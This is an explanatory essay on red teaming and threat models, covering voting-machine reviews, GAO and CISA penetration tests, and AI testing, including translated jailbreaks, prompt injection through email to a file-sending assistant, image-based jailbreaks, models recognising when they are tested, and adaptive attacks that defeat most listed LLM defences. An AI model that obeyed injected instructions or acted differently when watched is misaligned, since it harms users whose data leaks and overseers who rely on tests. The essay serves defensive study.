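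For *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*, Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007) had more than 800,000 lines of code to review, too many to check one by one in the time available. They focused on the parts most likely to matter, asking which people and components the system trusted, for what purposes, and whether they could exceed their authority. Their threat model has five types of attacker (outsiders, voters, poll workers, election officials and the vendor's employees) and three goals (false counts, preventing people from voting and breaking the secrecy of the ballot). This gives fifteen combinations that reviewers can consider without needing a past incident to suggest them.

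The reviewers found that Sequoia had apparently built the same cryptographic keys into all the equipment it shipped. Someone who obtained a machine in another state could extract the keys that protected elections in every California county using the system. A county could have kept a perfect record of its own incidents without learning this. But Blaze and colleagues warn that their review was particularly unlikely to find a back door hidden by a malicious programmer.

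The companies objected that the tests were unrealistic. According to a news report reposted by robalini (2007), they called the results worst-case scenarios that their own security measures and those of local election officials would counteract. Critics made the same complaint, according to WitnessLA, saying that Bowen did not have the scientists consider the layers of security in use.

Matt Blaze, who led the Sequoia code review, replied on his blog that the red teams had not cheated. Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review* quotes his view that they succeeded because the machines' built-in protections "simply don't work properly". He answered the charge of cheating but not the whole objection, since his own team accepted that whether the weaknesses were practical threats depended heavily on each county's precautions, which the team had not examined.

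The team's report gives a stronger reply, which is that many of the precautions seemed to assume the software was much more secure than it was. A seal may be good enough if a tampered machine can spoil only its own votes, but it must be much more reliable if one machine can infect the others. *Risks of E-voting* (Bishop and Wagner, 2007) describes malicious code that could spread from a voting machine to the county's central computer, and from there to every machine at the next election. On some of the systems, a voter could introduce the code in less than a minute while voting.

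California's instruction was therefore reasonable, as long as readers remember that the red teams established what an attacker could do if the precautions failed, not how often they fail. The machines were also the right place to start, because a flaw in a machine is present in every county that uses it, while precautions differ between the 58 counties and change with their staff. Bishop and Wagner add that federal testing had repeatedly missed such flaws, and that the three systems had surprisingly similar ones.

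Bowen announced her decision on 3 August 2007. Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reports that she withdrew approval from all three systems and then approved them again with conditions. Counties could use the Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens only for early voting and, on election day, for voters with disabilities, with a limit of one machine per polling place. Officials had to hand-count every vote cast on them. Hart's touchscreens and all three companies' paper-ballot scanners could stay in general use with tighter security and audits. Other conditions included reinstalling the software, banning modems and wireless connections, and keeping better track of who had handled the equipment.

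Many of these conditions were new precautions, which the red teams had not tested. One of the Sequoia attacks would probably succeed despite the full hand count, because the malicious software altered the printed record as well as the electronic one. If a voter noticed, the software let them correct the vote and stopped altering votes for a while. Vigna and colleagues concluded that no manual audit could detect this attack if most voters did not check their printouts. Allowing only one touchscreen in each polling place was a better defence, since it limited how many votes the attack could affect.

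### What a fixed list leaves out

Many tests of AI models use attacks chosen from a list written in advance. In a September 2026 paper, Gaikwad argues that such a benchmark can only measure how well an attacker searches the harms on its list. In several recent studies, automated attackers found more weaknesses on these benchmarks than human testers did, and more cheaply. Gaikwad argues that it doesn't follow that human red teams are becoming unnecessary, although some readers have drawn that conclusion.

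Suppose a chatbot has 100 weaknesses that matter to its users, and a benchmark's list of harms covers 80 of them. An attacker who finds 40 of those 80 scores 50%, and one who finds all 80 scores 100%. Neither finds any of the other 20, and even the perfect score doesn't reveal that they exist.

Gaikwad calls this problem the threat-model coverage gap, and defines it as the distance between the population a threat model is written for and the population that uses the system. Medicine has had the same problem. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so evidence about doses came mostly from men. Larger trials with the same rule would have measured the right dose for men more precisely, but would not have established the right dose for women. Manufacturers also calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen,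 mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients.

Somebody has to look for harms that aren't already on the list, and Gaikwad wants more of the testers to be people whose circumstances differ from the developers'. Gaikwad would also score tests separately on how efficiently they search a stated threat model, a task well suited to automation, and on how quickly they add kinds of harm missing from that threat model.

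A search confined to a list will, almost by definition, miss what the list omits. The further claim that these omissions follow a pattern, with failures concentrated among people the developers did not have in mind, could be false and needs testing. Gaikwad tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights that Meta released in 2024, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, and machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Another AI model, Llama Guard, judged whether each response was safe.

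Gaikwad left 25 requests about copyright out of the results because they measured ability instead of safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics on request, but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. None of the remaining 75 requests produced an unsafe response in English, so a developer who tested only in English would have found no failures. In the other languages, 35 of 375 responses were unsafe (9.3%), with between five and eight in each language.

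Gaikwad puts the probability of a split this uneven at 0.13% if the risk were the same in every language. That calculation probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the 375 prompts as independent when they are the same 75 requests in five translations. A rougher check compares only English and Swahili. Eight requests produced unsafe responses in Swahili, and none of those eight did in English. If the language made no difference, the chance that all eight would be unsafe only in Swahili would be 1 in 256. The result is a little less surprising because Swahili was one of the two worst languages, but the difference is still probably real.

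The causes are less clear. Gaikwad says the test cannot separate the effects of poor translation, mistakes by the judging model, the model's limited training in these languages, and cultural differences. Keeping only prompts on which two translation systems broadly agreed changed no language's rate by more than 2.4 percentage points, so bad translation is unlikely to explain everything. The test included no similar check on the judging model. The 24% rate for Yoruba on one group of 25 requests comes from six responses that no Yoruba speaker has read. Gaikwad regards the figures as a lower bound, since machine translation loses the slang and local references that a real attacker would use. That may be right about the prompts, but a judge that wrongly labels safe Yoruba responses as unsafe would inflate the figures.

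The test is also narrower than the argument it supports. Every request came from the English list, so the test showed that known harms can get through in other languages but did not uncover a new kind of harm. Gaikwad had to think of changing the language, but software then did the rest in about two hours on an ordinary computer.

Developers can fix such failures as users report them, and Gaikwad accepts that this helps. In 2023, other researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time using languages with little training data. The much lower rate here fits with developers having learned from such reports, although the two studies used different models and methods. But developers can only fix the failures reported to them, and those reports are likely to have the same bias towards English as the incident databases.

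### An example: an assistant that reads email

A hypothetical firm of 200 architects has spent a year using an AI assistant that reads employees' incoming email, searches the firm's shared folders and can send files to people outside. The assistant has sent about 20,000 files, and the firm has recorded no incidents. The lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that the assistant is secure, because a stolen floor plan would appear in the log as an ordinary sent file, and nobody reads the log unless a client complains.

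The firm chooses its attacks by starting with known attackers. One is the scammer from the Microsoft team's example, who hides instructions in an email. Others are criminals who take over suppliers' mailboxes to join existing conversations.

The firm then lists what must be true for the assistant to be safe. The assistant must treat the text of an incoming email as information and never as an order. It must send a client's files only to people entitled to them. An employee must approve each file before it is sent. The last condition is false even before any attack, because since the spring the assistant has sent files to recipients in the firm's address book without asking for approval. Suppliers are in the address book, so the supplier's mailbox becomes a more attractive target.

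Finally, the firm lets the red team decide what to explore in part of the test. A third of the firm's email is in Portuguese, so it asks for attacks in Portuguese too.

The threat model names three attackers.

| Attacker | What they want | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Confidential building plans to sell | Send emails and attachments to any employee |
| A criminal in control of a supplier's mailbox | The same plans | Reply in existing conversations from an address the assistant knows |
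| An employee about to join a competitor | Files from projects they don't work on | Give the assistant instructions directly |

The firm tests for one harm, a confidential file reaching somebody who is not entitled to it. It leaves out rude replies, service failures and files that the assistant sends to the wrong person when nobody is attacking. Misdirected files may well be the most common problem, but the firm can look for them in a sample of the log without simulating an attack. It writes down these exclusions and the reasons for them so that nobody later thinks the test covered them.

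The scope includes the live assistant, ten test mailboxes and a folder of fake client files that each carry a hidden mark. An attack by an outsider succeeds if a marked file reaches an address that the red team controls outside the firm. An attack by the employee succeeds if the assistant gives them a marked file from a project they are not allowed to access. The red team may send any text or attachment to the test mailboxes, and may use one supplier account and one employee account that the firm has created for the test. It may attack at any hour during a four-week period.

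The red team may not touch real client files, attack the company that hosts the firm's email, or telephone the staff. The first two limits protect people who have not agreed to the test. The ban on telephone calls is there mainly because the office manager dislikes the idea. Because of it, the test will not show whether a caller can persuade the help desk to reset an architect's password, which would let the caller give the assistant orders as the architect.

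## Choosing the testers, their access and their time

The architects have a plan of attack but still have to decide who will carry it out, how much to tell the testers about the assistant, and whether four weeks is long enough. Each decision affects what the test finds, even though the assistant stays the same.

### Who attacks

The cheapest testers are the two people in the firm's IT department. They know the assistant well, can start tomorrow, and can repeat the test after every update. But they also set it up, so they will probably think of the same dangers they thought of then, and they may be reluctant to report weaknesses because each one is their own mistake.

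A hired security company has no such pride to protect and has seen how other firms get things wrong. It will need time to learn the system, though, and it knows little about architecture. Its testers might not realise that the plans of a bank branch matter more than those of a garden shed. An architect could tell them which drawings a thief would pay for, and they also need someone who can write the attacks in Portuguese. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft gives a similar reason for looking beyond its own AI red team, which is that many of the most dangerous failures involve a specialist subject, language or region that no single internal team knows well enough.

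Opening the test to the public brings in people the company wouldn't have thought to hire. A bug bounty does this by paying for results. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). But people who find nothing rarely report it, so the company doesn't know how many people looked or where they looked.

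The architects' assistant handles confidential plans, and the partners don't want strangers experimenting with it. They hire two testers from a security company and lend them an architect and a Portuguese-speaking colleague for a few days each.

### How much to tell the testers

Testers who know nothing about the system start where a stranger would, and managers find the result easy to understand. But these testers spend much of their time finding out things that a patient criminal could learn at leisure. They might need a week to discover that the assistant sends files to anyone in the address book without asking for approval, which they would know on the first morning if the firm gave them the full design.

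Giving the testers full documents also has drawbacks. The stranger in the firm's threat model would not have them, so somebody will object that the attack was unrealistic. The firm can prepare for this by asking the testers to record which inside information each successful attack needed, as the California team did when it reported that none of its attacks on Sequoia's voting machines required the source code. Testers can also pick up the writers' mistaken beliefs from the documents, so they could spend a few days attacking the assistant before they read anything.

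### Weapons that two people could take over

The US Department of Defense has faced the same decisions on a much larger scale. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report to the Senate by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is mainly about weapons still under development. These were part of a portfolio on which the department planned to spend $1.66 trillion. The auditors read reports of security tests from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine major weapons programmes, the military's test organisations and the NSA.

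Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had mission-critical weaknesses, which could stop the weapon from doing its job. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team could see the operators' screens in real time and could manipulate the system. One team reported making users' terminals display a message telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Another downloaded 100 gigabytes of data.

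The testers used fairly simple methods. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software with unchanged default passwords, which the testers looked up on the internet. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. An ordinary scan caused parts of some systems to shut down, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons after scanning. Some programmes did better. One system satisfactorily kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people with physical access, such as a visitor on a tour of a ship.

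The defenders often did not notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". On one weapon, the intrusion alarm correctly identified the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. Several systems recorded the testers' activity in logs that nobody read.

In one test, the team rebooted a system so that it briefly could not carry out its mission. The operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. A real attacker could have done the same without anyone filing an incident report.

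Even when operators noticed the intruders, they could not always respond effectively. In one test they tried to block the intruders, who easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

Earlier assessments had already found some of the weaknesses. One team found that the programme had corrected only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and used the uncorrected ones to take control. Officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being implemented. Another team exploited ten weaknesses that earlier testers had reported.

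The most striking of these stories are single cases, and GAO warns that they do not apply to every weapon. Outsiders cannot check the stories because GAO left out details that might identify particular systems. Some programmes may also have fixed their weaknesses before the weapons entered service. The general finding is better supported, because the Pentagon's director of operational testing reported in 2017 that tests consistently found mission-critical weaknesses.

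The tests cannot show whether the department's later reforms worked. Weapons take so long to develop that, as GAO points out, tests up to 2017 should mostly reflect the older policies. From 2014 the department issued or revised at least 15 policies and guidance documents. One memorandum required testers to treat cyber threats as rigorously as other threats, and a 2017 instruction made cybersecurity a requirement for every programme. The department was also increasing the number of long tests, while struggling to hire and keep the specialists it needed.

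### What the weapons testers had no time to try

GAO concluded that the department probably knew about only a small part of its weapons' weaknesses, because the tests were too short and too narrow. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours with the system because outside factors cut its test short. Defence officials told GAO that a determined enemy could spend months or years on the same target.

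The Pentagon's testing director noted that longer tests generally find more weaknesses. To illustrate roughly how large the effect could be, suppose that testers have a 2% chance of finding a particular weakness on any working day. Their chance of finding it in five days, or about 41 hours, is 1 − 0.98⁵, or roughly 10%. It rises to about 70% in twelve weeks, the minimum length of the attack in a European bank test, and to over 99% in a working year. In practice, the daily chance would not be constant, because testers spend the first days learning how the system works.

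For the same reason, a quick success is a poor measure of how insecure a system is. A test official told GAO that the nine seconds it took to break a password was not a useful metric. It makes no real difference to an enemy with months to work whether a password takes a few hours or a few days to break.

The length of a test also affects which weaknesses the testers find. A team with little time looks for the easiest or most effective way in and has no reason to map the others. If the owner closes that route, an enemy can use one the testers never tried. The two people who took control of a weapon in a day showed that it was insecure, but they did not list everything that needed fixing.

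The tests also left out whole categories of attack and restricted the testers in other ways, for practical reasons that would not constrain an enemy. The testers generally did not attack industrial control systems, which can run a ship's engines and fire suppression, or devices without an internet connection. None of the tests that GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. Another team could not use classified networks because of security concerns, and a third worked in a laboratory and had to simulate the weapon's communications with the outside world.

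Many programme officials believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Officials from one defence agency could not point to any test results and instead listed the security controls they had installed. Other officials rejected their test results. In one programme, they objected that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. In another, they complained that the testers had asked for design details, and said a test was unrealistic if it relied on the programme office to identify the problem areas.

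The test organisations and NSA officials dismissed this objection. They said that enemies do not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the testers received the extra information and access so that they could imitate moderate to advanced attackers more closely. The programme office can quickly give testers a design that a foreign intelligence service could spend a year working out.

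That is a good answer where the likely enemy is a well-funded state, as with a missile or a warship. It would be weaker for a small company whose attackers are mostly opportunists, since few of them would spend a year on it. The testers' reports also tended to portray attackers of low to moderate skill, so some teams may have known as much as a strong enemy would while using only the tools of a weak one. The officials' objection does little to explain the worst results. An enemy can look up a default password without design documents, and the testers' extra access doesn't explain why operators ignored an alarm that was always red.

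### Conflicts of interest and legal protection

Testers usually depend on somebody with a stake in the result. The architects' IT staff work for the managers who bought the assistant. A security company wants to be hired again, so it may soften a report that would embarrass its client. It may also exaggerate a minor flaw, because a report with no findings looks like a waste of money. A client can also influence the result by excluding the weakest part of the system from the test.

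The architects pay the testers a fixed fee, whatever they find. The testers send their report to the partners instead of the IT department, and must list in it what they were not allowed to attack, including the help desk's telephone. These simple precautions are probably enough for a firm that wants the truth for its own use. If clients or regulators will rely on the result, someone outside the firm should choose the testers or at least read the full report.

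GAO was more independent than most testers, because it answers to Congress and has no contract with the Department of Defense to lose. Even so, the department reviewed the report for security before clearing it for publication. GAO told the public that the weapons were insecure but not which ones, and saved the details for a classified briefing.

Outside testers also need legal protection, because breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in most countries and a tester's methods look the same as a criminal's. The architects therefore give their testers a signed letter stating which accounts they may attack, by what methods and between which dates, with the phone number of a partner who can confirm it at night. The letter covers only what the firm has the right to authorise, which does not include its email host's servers. The weapons testers could not test a contractor's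 network for much the same reason. An attacker's safest route into a system might therefore be through a part that its owner cannot give anyone permission to test.

People who test a public chatbot on their own initiative usually have no written permission. They may be breaking the terms of service, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for AI evaluation and red teaming, in which developers would promise not to punish good-faith research. This promise would most help researchers whose findings the company would prefer not to see, since invited testers already have permission.

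### How the team changes what an AI test finds

The choice of testers can affect whether a red team finds a model's weaknesses. In Gaikwad's language experiment, a team that worked only in English would have reported none.

The dialects testers write in can also matter. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* cites a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models assigned speakers of African-American English less prestigious jobs and more severe criminal judgments than speakers of Standard American English. Testers who write only in Standard American English could work for months without finding this bias.

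The paper's own evidence comes from interviews with 22 people who create or evaluate red teaming datasets. Their academic backgrounds influenced whether they saw the task as exploration or as classification. Someone exploring might continue a conversation for an hour to see where it leads, while someone classifying will want prompts and responses that fit categories. The interviews also suggest that practitioners tend to overlook the context, the kind of interaction and the particular user, even though some risks appear only over several turns of a conversation. Interviews can't measure how many more failures one approach would find than the other.

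Instructions and the number of attempts also affect what testers find. Testers told to produce as many failures as possible have an incentive to repeat an easy trick, while those told to find the worst failure might spend all week on one. If Microsoft's team had run each of its image prompts once instead of 50 times, it would have had only one picture of a secretary and could not have seen a pattern.

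Testers' access also limits what they can find, since nobody can imitate the email scammer from a chat window alone. A special testing interface can give the model clues that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Testers give the model fewer clues when they use the ordinary product through ordinary accounts.

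### A test open to the public

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online red teaming exercise that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran in September and October 2024, as part of a NIST pilot for a programme called Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI. The exercise was open to any US resident aged eighteen or over. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers and security specialists, and enrolled 457 people.

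The participants attacked three language models in a contest with set objectives. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. A spoiler does little harm, but anyone can recognise one. Few members of the public could judge whether a model's instructions for making a poison would work.

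The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held in person at a security conference from 24 to 26 October. Four model owners submitted systems, including software that generated video from text and software that answered questions about documents. The testers worked in two teams and tried to make the systems fail in six categories of risk taken from a NIST framework. They also had to assess how useful the framework was, so they could object if its categories did not fit what they saw.

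Later that year, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held a third exercise, on bias in nine countries and languages. According to Kennedy and colleagues, it produced data for building new benchmarks, so later fixed test sets could include what the volunteers found.

The case for inviting the public is that in-house testers may know too much about the system, may be too similar to each other, and may prefer the developer's categories of harm to those that users would choose. Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises can correct this and produce meaningful results, but they helped to organise the exercises, and their short paper gives no count of the failures that the volunteers found. The paper is good evidence that a government agency can recruit hundreds of people for such a test, but it does not establish that they found anything a small team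 of professionals would have missed.

Choosing the second team by score may also have undone some of the benefit, because the highest scorers were the people best at the organisers' tasks. A nurse who noticed a dangerous error outside the listed objectives might have scored nothing and been left out. However, Kennedy and colleagues report that the selected testers came from a broad range of backgrounds and disciplines.

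### Outside testers at AI companies

AI companies' recent arrangements with outside testers differ in how much independence the testers have and in what they test.

In July 2026 Microsoft announced its two-part External Red Team Alliance. In the first part, it gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents for research on AI safety and security. The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft does not set the research questions or require particular results. Pistorius (2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) announced the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If every laboratory received that much, the total was $450,000, which is less than the sum of three of OpenAI's largest bug bounties.

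Researchers who have received a gift with no conditions are freer to criticise than a contractor waiting for the next job, though they may still hope for another gift. But the gift does not oblige them to attack a Microsoft product. In the second part of the alliance, which is closer to red teaming in the strict sense, Microsoft is assembling a network of specialists who can join its tests when its own staff lack expertise in the subject, language or type of attack.

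OpenAI has hired outsiders for the narrower purpose of testing its security. On 2 November 2026 it announced that it was preparing a security "sprint" in which its staff and researchers from the company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. Four days later it announced that another company, Hacktron, would test its connections to third-party services, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports. These connections are a sensible target because a service can be secure by itself and still accept a message from another service that it should reject.

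Both projects are about the security of OpenAI's own systems. They may show whether an intruder could get into the company's platforms, but a good result would reveal little about whether its models would help someone plan a crime. The arrangement with Cathedral is also more a collaboration than an independent inspection. Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praised OpenAI in the announcement, before the sprint had begun, for "setting an important example".

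Government testers don't depend on a company for future contracts, but they do need its cooperation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has worked with OpenAI to red team the security of OpenAI's AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent, and to explore how outside evaluators can help find and fix weaknesses. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Microsoft plans to work with CAISI to develop shared datasets and more systematic methods for adversarial testing, which could make different teams' results easier to compare.

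The broadest promise of outside scrutiny is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

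An auditor might only read the company's procedures and confirm that staff follow them, or might try to get past the controls, as a red team would. The weapons tests strongly support the second approach, because testers routinely defeated the controls that officials had listed. Officials told GAO that penetration test results were a better guide to security than compliance documents.

The accord allows either approach, and later statements have not settled the matter. On 3 December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Monitoring a model's safety is different from assessing whether the company's controls work, and could be a much larger job.

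The companies will choose their own auditors, so the auditors, like any hired testers, have a reason to keep the client happy. The independent board committee is a partial safeguard, because the auditors can report problems to it instead of to the managers responsible for them. The companies must hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor could therefore spend the first month without any agreed standards to audit against. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

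## Running the simulated attack

Most exercises against an organisation follow the same steps. Someone with the authority to approve the attack does so in writing. The red team and the organisation agree on rules of engagement, which state what the team may do, whom it must tell about urgent problems and when it must stop. The team starts from an agreed point, such as the public internet or an ordinary employee's laptop, and works towards its objectives while logging its actions. Afterwards, it reviews the log with the defenders.

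The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which keeps the catalogue of exploited flaws, also tests other organisations' networks by attacking them, and publishes accounts of some of these exercises. One of the most detailed describes a test of a large, unnamed civilian organisation in the federal government.

### Five months inside a federal network

Most red teams need the system owner's signed permission, but US law lets CISA look for threats and weaknesses in federal information systems without an agency's permission. CISA did not warn this organisation's defenders about the exercise. A few insiders, called trusted agents, knew about it and could receive urgent messages, much like the control team in a European bank test.

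The exercise lasted about eight months in 2023, and the team spent the last three months working openly with the defenders. In the first phase, the team imitated hackers employed by a foreign state. It aimed to take over the organisation's domain, which controls accounts and permissions on its Windows computers, and then to find routes into other networks.

The team started from the public internet. It examined the organisation's outward-facing machines and found a web server missing a security update that was three months overdue. The team got in through this flaw and then had to decide whether to report it. Reporting it might alert the defenders and close the team's way in, but a criminal might use the same flaw if the team kept quiet. Rules of engagement should settle this question in advance.

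The team promptly told the trusted agents about the flaw, but the organisation took more than two weeks to install the update and did not thoroughly investigate the affected servers. CISA thinks a proper investigation would have found traces of the intrusion and prompted the organisation to treat it as a serious incident. About two weeks after the break-in, code for exploiting the flaw appeared in a popular public hacking tool. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw, and added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 February 2023. The team had apparently used the flaw before then, so testers who chose their attacks only from the catalogue would have had no reason to try it.

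From the web server, the team took over a whole section of the network that ran on Solaris, an operating system for servers. It recovered a weak administrator password with the help of an old backup file that any user could read. The team kept its access to sensitive databases and web applications for months, and found personal information. But it could not access the Windows computers because it had no passwords for them.

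Meanwhile the team was trying to get in by sending deceptive emails to employees who dealt with the public. One of them fell for it, which gave the team access to that person's computer. On a shared drive, the team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left behind. Two of the accounts had extensive administrator powers, and nobody had changed their passwords for over eight years. The team eventually used these accounts to take over the entire domain and reach the organisation's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection.

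The red team then looked for ways into partner organisations elsewhere in the federal government. At one partner, it cracked the password of an account that had too few permissions to get the team any further, but used the account to find a more powerful one at a second partner. It cracked that account's password too, and reached one of the second partner's computers from the original network. CISA says that ordinary assessments rarely test such routes, because of network ownership and legal agreements. CISA's authority over federal systems probably helped, since a company's red team would have needed permission from each partner.

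The defenders detected none of this during the first phase. A bug in the team's software sent out 8 gigabytes of data in one afternoon, and the organisation's tools did not classify even that as unusual.

After meeting its initial objectives, the team began using a wider range of tools and imitating less skilled attackers, hoping that somebody would notice. This is a good use of the last weeks of an exercise, because if defenders miss even a clumsy intruder, the problem is their monitoring rather than the intruder's skill. The organisation's identity management system blocked some common techniques, so the team had to rely partly on accounts that the organisation had never enrolled in it.

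The team disguised its files but left the organisation's system logs intact, so the defenders could later reconstruct what had happened. They needed records from individual machines, internal and outgoing traffic, and logins to see the full extent of the intrusion. A real intruder might have deleted some of these. CISA still found that the organisation had not collected, kept or analysed its logs effectively.

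A red team also needs its own log, recording the time, the machine and the action for each step. If a server fails during the exercise, the owner will want to know whether the team caused it. During the joint review, CISA's team helped the defenders work out which strange events it had caused and which might be signs of a real intruder. Without a good record, the defenders could waste days investigating the testers' activity, or dismiss a real intrusion as part of the exercise.

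The review lasted three months, with regular meetings between the team, senior managers and technical staff. The team showed how particular techniques had got past the existing alarms, which mostly detected files and addresses already known to be malicious. The team had avoided reusing file names and other identifiable details, so those alarms had little to match. It proposed alarms based on behaviour instead. CISA also said that bureaucracy and decentralised teams had hindered the defenders.

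### When the defenders notice

In August 2026 CISA published an account of two exercises it had run at the same time with similar methods. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that the team took over the domain and reached cloud systems at both targets, a government services organisation and a water utility.

The government organisation never noticed the simulated attack. Its security staff were receiving thousands of false alarms, many of them ranked as more serious than the real ones. The red team was reading the staff's email and saw that they had looked at one set of alerts it had caused. The staff could not work out who owned the system or what it was for, and marked the alerts as false.

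The water utility did much better at first. The testers entered three computers by email, and the utility's staff isolated them within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to WaterISAC's water industry bulletin *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

CISA then continued the exercise from an "assumed breach", as if an attacker had already got inside. The team found a password stored as readable text, took over the domain and gained access to every employee's cloud mailbox. The defenders blocked the team's attempt to enter the network that controls the utility's equipment, but Paganini notes that the route still existed.

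An assumed breach is less realistic because the testers skip a stage that this utility handled well, but it shows what would happen if staff missed one email. Organisations that expect to stop the testers early should probably agree on such a starting point beforehand, because otherwise a quick success for the defenders leaves the rest of the network untested.

### The same steps for an AI system

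Testers of an AI system also need permission, limits and a log, but they have more trouble deciding what counts as success. Sensible people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is dangerous, while they are unlikely to disagree about whether a red team has taken over a domain.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The same model can do much more damage summarising patient records than helping somebody write a story. The system's abilities also matter. Larger models can often follow encoded instructions that smaller ones cannot read, so trying them on a small model would probably waste the testers' time. Before they start, testers should write down which behaviours count as failures, with borderline examples, or they will be tempted to adjust the definition to fit what they find.

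Testers can sometimes confirm that an attack succeeded without having to argue about it. *Securing the AI Agent*, a technical report by Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes software that tests AI agents through conversation and uses planted markers to verify its findings. If a secret marker turns up where it shouldn't be, the agent has leaked it. This works well for detecting stolen information but doesn't help testers judge whether medical advice is bad.

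The testers also need to record exactly what they attacked, including the model's version, its standing instructions, any filters, the tools it can use and the data it can reach. A product's name isn't enough. Yang and colleagues point out that some AI projects use a "latest" label that moves from one release to the next, so a team could test one version on Monday and another on Friday under the same name.

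Testing the model without the rest of the product can miss the most serious attacks. In one operation, Microsoft's red team combined several weaknesses to make an AI application run a script and hand over private user data. A model with no access to code or data could not have done this. In another operation, the team tested a model that took both text and images. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the instructions were in an image, so testing it with text alone would have made it look much safer than it was.

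The testers then have to keep trying. A language model can respond differently to the same message, so one refusal is weak evidence that the message won't work. A message that works one time in twenty will still fail twenty times in a row about 36% of the time. A skilled tester also looks for clues in each refusal and changes the next try accordingly. A campaign is one complete attempt, including all the tries that build on each other, and may take five messages or five hundred.

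Campaigns cost money, and hosted systems often limit how many messages a user can send. Yang and colleagues therefore have their software escalate step by step and stop according to fixed rules. This is sensible, but the report should state the rules. If the software stops after ten refusals without breaking the system, the owner learns little about whether an attacker who sent a hundred messages would succeed.

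A successful attack on an AI system can produce something harmful, such as working malicious code, a stranger's medical records or instructions for a weapon. The testers should agree beforehand who may see this material, where they will keep it and when they will delete it. They should run any code only on an isolated computer. The report can usually describe a dangerous answer without reproducing it. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to possess in many countries whatever the reason, so testers need legal advice before they try to produce it. People who spend weeks reading violent or abusive text may need breaks from it.

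### Replaying old attacks and inventing new ones

Skipping the campaigns and sending the system a list of attacks that worked elsewhere can give misleading results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of this. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful material out of a model, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the model will read, like the scammer who writes to an email assistant.

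For most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But researchers in this field have mostly tested defences with fixed lists of known attacks, or with automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose a method of attack for each defence. Their programs proposed an attack, scored the result, and used the score to improve the next attack.

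| What the defence does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Adds or rearranges instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95% each; RPO, 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Checks text with a separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90% each; PIGuard, 71% |
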